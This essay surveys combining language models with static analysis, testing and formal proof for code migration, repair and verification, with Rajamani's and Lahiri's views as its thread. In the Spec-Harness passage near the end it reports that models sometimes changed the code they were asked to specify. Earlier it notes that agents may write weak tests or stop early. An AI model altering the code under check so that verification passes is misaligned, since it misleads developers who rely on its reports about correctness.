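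CodePlan's analysis also lacks the guarantee that SLAM offered. It may miss a connection that arises only when the program runs, or an unwritten assumption, such as one function relying on another to return a sorted list. Bairi and colleagues expected the analysis to work less well in languages such as JavaScript, where it is harder to tell from a program's text how its parts fit together. CodePlan also didn't edit configuration files, which often need to change in a real migration.

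### Programming without reading code

All these tools suit people who can read a program or at least understand a build error, but Rajamani also talked on the podcast about people who can't. Programming language researchers had long wanted to let non-programmers write programs, but had managed it only in narrow areas, such as Excel's Flash Fill, which fills in a column by working from examples. Language models could suddenly turn a description in ordinary language into Python.

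If the generated Python doesn't work, Rajamani asked, "what am I supposed to do if I don't know Python?" The user has to debug a language she chose this method to avoid. Rajamani wanted the system to explain to a lawyer, accountant or doctor, in her own language, how it had interpreted her request and what program it was writing. He also wanted her to be able to run the program on an input, say what she disliked about the result and ask for a change, much as programmers do with code.

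Rajamani gave the example of a teacher in rural India who asks a system for a lesson plan in her students' language. His colleagues were building such an assistant, called VeLLM. He considered her a programmer in some sense, because she too may get a result she doesn't like and need a way to correct it.

He presented this as an opportunity and didn't explain how to ensure that the system described a program accurately. Suppose a shopkeeper asks for the total of her unpaid invoices, and the system replies that it will add up every invoice with no payment against it. She can see that this leaves out customers who have paid half. But if the explanation correctly includes those customers and the code skips them, reading the explanation won't reveal the error. She would have to run the program on a few invoices whose total she already knows.

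## Since mid-2024: coding agents, proofs and the problem of the right specification

In June 2024 Rajamani handed the India lab to Venkat Padmanabhan and took on his current job, which is meant to make large software engineering teams more productive by combining language models with checking tools. On his Microsoft Research page he promised more information "in due course", but he doesn't appear to have given a public talk or interview about the work since.

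A Microsoft team called the Future of Scalable Software Engineering (FoSSE) has a very similar aim. In an undated job advertisement, Microsoft described the team's objective as using AI to modernise very large programs, and asked for engineers who could combine coding agents with static analysis or testing. No public page seems to name Rajamani as the team's leader. His documented link to it is through an older Microsoft Research project, *AI-Driven Software Engineering*, which has since ended. Its members included Rajamani, Akash Lal, Aseem Rastogi, Pantazis Deligiannis and Rahul Sharma. The last four, with others, wrote the two papers on C and Rust that FoSSE presented in 2025.

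Rajamani isn't an author of either paper, and early versions came out in October 2023 and April 2024, before he changed jobs. The papers are evidence of what his close colleagues achieved with the combination he favours, not of his own work in the new role.

### Safer C and repaired Rust

A C program can read or write past the end of an array, and attackers exploit such mistakes. Memory errors of this kind account for about 70% of the security bugs that Microsoft fixes and catalogues each year, according to a company study that Rastogi and Deligiannis cited in *LLMs for safe low-level programming* (2025). Checked C, a safer dialect of C, prevents these errors, but programmers must first annotate their code. For a function that sums the first `n` elements of an array `p`, the annotation states that `p` has at least `n` elements. The compiler can then make sure the function stays inside the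 array, and every caller has to pass an array that is long enough.

Adding annotations to an old program is slow, and conventional tools can infer only some of them. *LLM Assistance for Memory Safety* (Mohammed, Lal and colleagues, 2025) describes MSA, a tool that uses a language model to infer annotations that those tools miss. MSA divides the program into pieces that fit in a prompt and, like CodePlan, uses a dependency graph to add the relevant context. On programs of up to 20,000 lines, it inferred 86% of the annotations that the best conventional tools could not.

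The model's mistakes do little harm here. The compiler guarantees memory safety even when an annotation is wrong, so a bad one may stop the program from compiling or running but can't introduce a memory-safety vulnerability. This is close to an ideal case for combining models with analysis, because the model does work that used to need an expert and nobody has to trust it. Nobody has to write a new specification either, since every C program should stay within the bounds of its arrays. But memory safety doesn't guarantee a correct result, and a function that summed only the first `n` − 1 elements by mistake would also be memory-safe.

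The other paper is about Rust, whose compiler already enforces memory safety but rejects a lot of code that programmers then struggle to fix. RustAssistant sends the compiler's error message and the relevant code to a model, applies the suggested edit and recompiles, repeating until the errors are gone. At best, it fixed about 74% of real compilation errors from the top 100 Rust repositories on GitHub.

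In Rastogi and Deligiannis's example, a program compares two values of a type called `VerbosityLevel`, and the compiler rejects the code because the programmer hasn't defined an order for them. The model fixes this by adding the standard declarations that make values comparable. By default, Rust then ranks the levels in the order the programmer listed them. If she listed the most verbose level first but the comparison assumes it comes last, the repaired code will compile and get every comparison backwards. Deligiannis therefore suggested running a project's tests after the code compiles.

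FoSSE's ambitions go well beyond 20,000 lines of code. Neowin's *Microsoft veteran wants to replace every single line of C/C++ code* identified Galen Hunt as a member of the group, by then part of Microsoft's CoreAI division. In a December 2025 post, reprinted in van Deursen's *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, Hunt wrote that he wanted to eliminate all of Microsoft's C and C++ by 2030. Algorithms would build a graph of the code and guide AI agents in changing it. According to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft engineer sparks debate with goal to eliminate C and C++* (2025), he later clarified that this was a research project and not a plan to rewrite Windows.

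Hunt's target was one million lines per engineer per month. To read that much code, an engineer would have to get through about 95 lines a minute, eight hours every working day, so nearly all the checking would have to be automatic.

### Agents that run their own checks

It is less clear that special tools are needed for this. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and acts on the results over many steps. That covers most of what Jigsaw did in 2022, when it ran the model's code, detected a failure and tried something else. An agent that invents a method name will get an error when it compiles the code, without a monitor to mask the name. If it changes a function, it can search the repository for the callers. Models have also become much better, so they make fewer of these mistakes. In Lunghi and colleagues' best case for static analysis, a model that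 criticised its own work came within a percentage point of one guided by an analyser, although it used far more tokens.

Moonen (2025) raised a different doubt in a keynote on source code analysis. Software now contains models and prompts as well as ordinary code, and traditional static analysis isn't enough to predict how those parts will behave. Moonen expected quality assurance to move from testing towards monitoring software as it runs. This doubt concerns programs that contain language models, so it has less force against Rajamani's argument, which is about ordinary programs that language models write.

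The natural reply to the first objection is that a compiler is a static analysis tool, and a test suite is a check outside the model. An agent that calls them already combines a language model with analysis and testing, as Rajamani proposed. But in Jigsaw and CodePlan, a fixed procedure decided when to call the model, whereas an agent decides when to call the tools. Models can also work inside the tools. *Testing and Analysis in the AI Era* (Cadar, 2026) described a technique that uses a language model to infer what a software patch is meant to do.

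This reply is correct, but partly because it weakens Rajamani's claim. Hardly anyone disputes that agents should compile their code. People disagree about whether a project needs more than its existing compiler and tests, and whether the agent should be in charge of them. An agent that writes its own tests can write weak ones, and it can also stop too early. When CodePlan found ten places that needed a new `api_endpoint` entry, the type checker had reported no error, so an agent relying on it would have had no reason to keep looking.

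### What the tests miss

Tests can accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, was a standard measure of coding agents until OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A Microsoft audit also flagged 22 tasks in DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0 as flawed, as Makeshift reported in *Iteratively improving public benchmarks* (2026).

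The coding company Cognition instead judged a model's changes in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) by whether a project's maintainer would merge them. A maintainer may reject working code that is hard to read or maintain, so a model could fail on half its changes even if all of them worked. But a team that has to keep working with the code will care about those qualities too.

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produced three things for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified: a formal specification, a version of the fix in a language that a verifier can check, and a proof that the fix meets the specification.

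One of the issues concerns Matplotlib, a Python library that cut off parts of some histograms because it calculated the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The specification requires every point to lie within the edges and each edge to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, an enormous, mostly empty plot would meet the specification.

Proving that everything a fix calls is correct would be impractical, so the system replaces existing functions with assumptions about what they do and tests those assumptions on many inputs. It also confirms that the original, buggy code fails the proof. However, the verifier checks only a counterpart of the Python patch, written in another language. Ma and colleagues compared each counterpart with the real code on at least 100,000 inputs but could not prove that the two always agree.

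They then gave the issues to Claude Opus 4.8, which resolved 85.0% of them. About a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test still handled some input wrongly, which would leave only about 64% of the issues with a patch that had no known flaw. When the model received a correct formal specification, it resolved 95.1% of the issues.

Some of that ten-point gain may have little to do with proof. The agent that wrote the correct specifications could see the original developers' fix and the hidden tests, and it adjusted each specification so that code meeting it would pass those tests. The specifications could therefore give the model information that was missing from the issue report. And if many of the tests are too strict, as OpenAI found, some of the specifications may be too, and a few of the patches judged flawed may be correct. The fixes were also small, averaging two functions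 and 14 lines. Even so, a lot of the specifications would have to be bad to explain why a quarter of the passing patches were judged flawed.

This evidence supports only part of Sharma and colleagues' 2022 prediction that better models would still need Jigsaw for guardrails. They were right about the guardrails, because a model far stronger than Codex still writes wrong patches that pass the tests, and users need some way to find them. The sceptics are right about Jigsaw, which no longer exists and whose repairs to variable names and parentheses are routine work for an agent. The sceptics are also right to doubt the original reasoning that models inherently don't understand code. A model that resolves 85% of real issues must understand a good deal about what code does, at least in any sense that matters for fixing it. The better reason for checking code is that capable programmers, human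 or AI, still make mistakes.

### Proving the wrong thing

Proofs used to take too much work for most software, but agents can now do much of that work. In one version of their benchmark, Ma and colleagues had an agent write the proofs and a compiler check them. But programmers seldom start with a precise statement of what their software should do, and if the statement is wrong, proving that the software meets it doesn't show that the software does what they want.

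Suppose the specification for a sorting program is that its output must be in order. Here is a program that meets it:

```
def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

A specification for sorting might require only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order, and a verifier will correctly prove this for every possible input. To rule the program out, the specification must also require the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. The missing requirement is easy to see here because everyone knows what sorting means, but it's much harder to notice one in a billing system.

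Models often leave requirements out of the specifications they write. When Ma and colleagues asked the agent to write its own specification and verify its patch against that specification, it resolved no more issues than it did unaided. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit in which other models searched for faults. The faulty ones usually covered only part of the required behaviour, as "the output is in order" does for a sorting program.

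The team also reported that 92% of specifications failed the audit where the agent hadn't resolved the issue, compared with 51% where it had. These figures must count specifications differently from the 56% overall pass rate, since more than half can't have passed overall if more than half failed in both groups. They still suggest that an agent can often fix an issue without being able to state precisely what a correct fix is. A proof that code met one of those faulty specifications would not have shown that the code was correct.

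Shuvendu Lahiri, who worked with Rajamani on monitor-guided decoding, thinks the gap between intent and code should now be the field's main concern. In *Intent Formalization*, he argued in March 2026 that reliable code depends less on better code generation than on automatically turning what people want into specifications that a computer can check. Rajamani had described the same gap in 2007, but there is no public sign of whether he agrees with Lahiri's case for intent formalization.

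Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list, which could mean keeping one copy of each repeated number or removing every copy. Jigsaw used an example from the user to resolve the same ambiguity. Lahiri thinks agents make such misunderstandings more dangerous, because the code they produce looks right and they produce it faster than people can review it.

Rajamani doesn't think every program needs a full specification. A few tests may be enough for a minor script, while a program that reads data from the internet may need a proof. In the most demanding cases, programmers can write the specification in a specialised language and generate the code from it. The 3DGen system used this approach to produce verified code for reading 20 standard network formats, starting from their published English descriptions.

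Lahiri proposes checking the specification itself by trying it on examples before any code exists. A good specification should accept the right output and reject altered versions of it. For sorting 3, 1, 2, the specification "the output is in order" accepts the right output, 1, 2, 3, and rejects 2, 1, 3, but it also accepts 1, 2 and 1, 2, 4. Adding the requirement that the output have the same elements as the input makes it reject all three altered versions. This kind of test can catch errors that people miss. Expert reviewers had labelled one specification for finding the elements common to two lists as "strong", although a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

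The test still needs right answers, and Lahiri acknowledged that only the user can supply them. His TiCoder system therefore looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree, and asks the user whether a particular output is what she wants. In a study of 15 professional developers, those using TiCoder judged AI-generated code correctly about twice as often. That is a large effect from a few questions, but the study was small and used benchmark problems. And if the candidates all make the same wrong assumption, they won't disagree about it, so TiCoder won't ask the user about it.

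*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026), which Lahiri co-wrote, measured how often verified specifications are too weak. Six language models and two older tools wrote specifications for 782 short Java methods, and a verifier accepted 14,936 of these specifications. Of those accepted, 22.7% placed no requirement on the result. In about 5.6%, some of which may overlap with the first group, the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

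One of the methods swaps the case of a letter, so that "a" becomes "A". The model's specification required only that a lower-case letter produce some capital letter, and it put no useful constraint on the result for capitals, so a method that turned every letter into "Q" would have passed. The specification was also too strict, because it excluded characters such as "+", which the real method accepts and returns unchanged.

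These results probably make current models look worse than they are. Several of the six models tested were old by late 2026, including GPT-4o and CodeLlama, and the prompts made a big difference. With one set of prompts, 2.6% of verified specifications lacked a requirement on the result, compared with about a third with the other two. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code also wrote adequate specifications for more methods when given Spec-Harness feedback on which part was too weak or too strict. A deeper limitation is that the models wrote these specifications from the code, so if the code does the wrong thing, a specification that describes it perfectly will also be wrong.

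Reusing specifications would reduce the work, as it did for SLAM, where one rule about locks served thousands of drivers. In the 2026 PLDI keynote *Happiness U-Curve*, the speaker proposed collecting patterns that recur across specifications and using them as templates for new ones. "The output has the same elements as the input" would make a good template, since it applies to shuffling and reordering as well as sorting. Someone still has to decide which templates apply to a given program.

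Abhik Roychoudhury, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, and colleagues have proposed that people should be able to trust an AI software engineer's work at least as much as a human engineer's. This standard doesn't depend on a complete specification, which human engineers seldom have either. The report of an NII Shonan Meeting (2025) that Roychoudhury co-organised notes that engineers are reluctant to write formal specifications, and that large systems usually have no formal description of what they should do. Slides published by ACM India (2026) for a talk on AutoCodeRover, his group's coding agent, emphasise verifying generated code when it is added to an existing project.

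This is a more attainable standard than proof, but people trust human engineers' work partly because colleagues read it. Microsoft (2026) has reported that manual review is breaking down because so many changes now arrive. If reviewers can't read most of what agents write, that code will need stronger automatic checks than human code did to earn the same trust.
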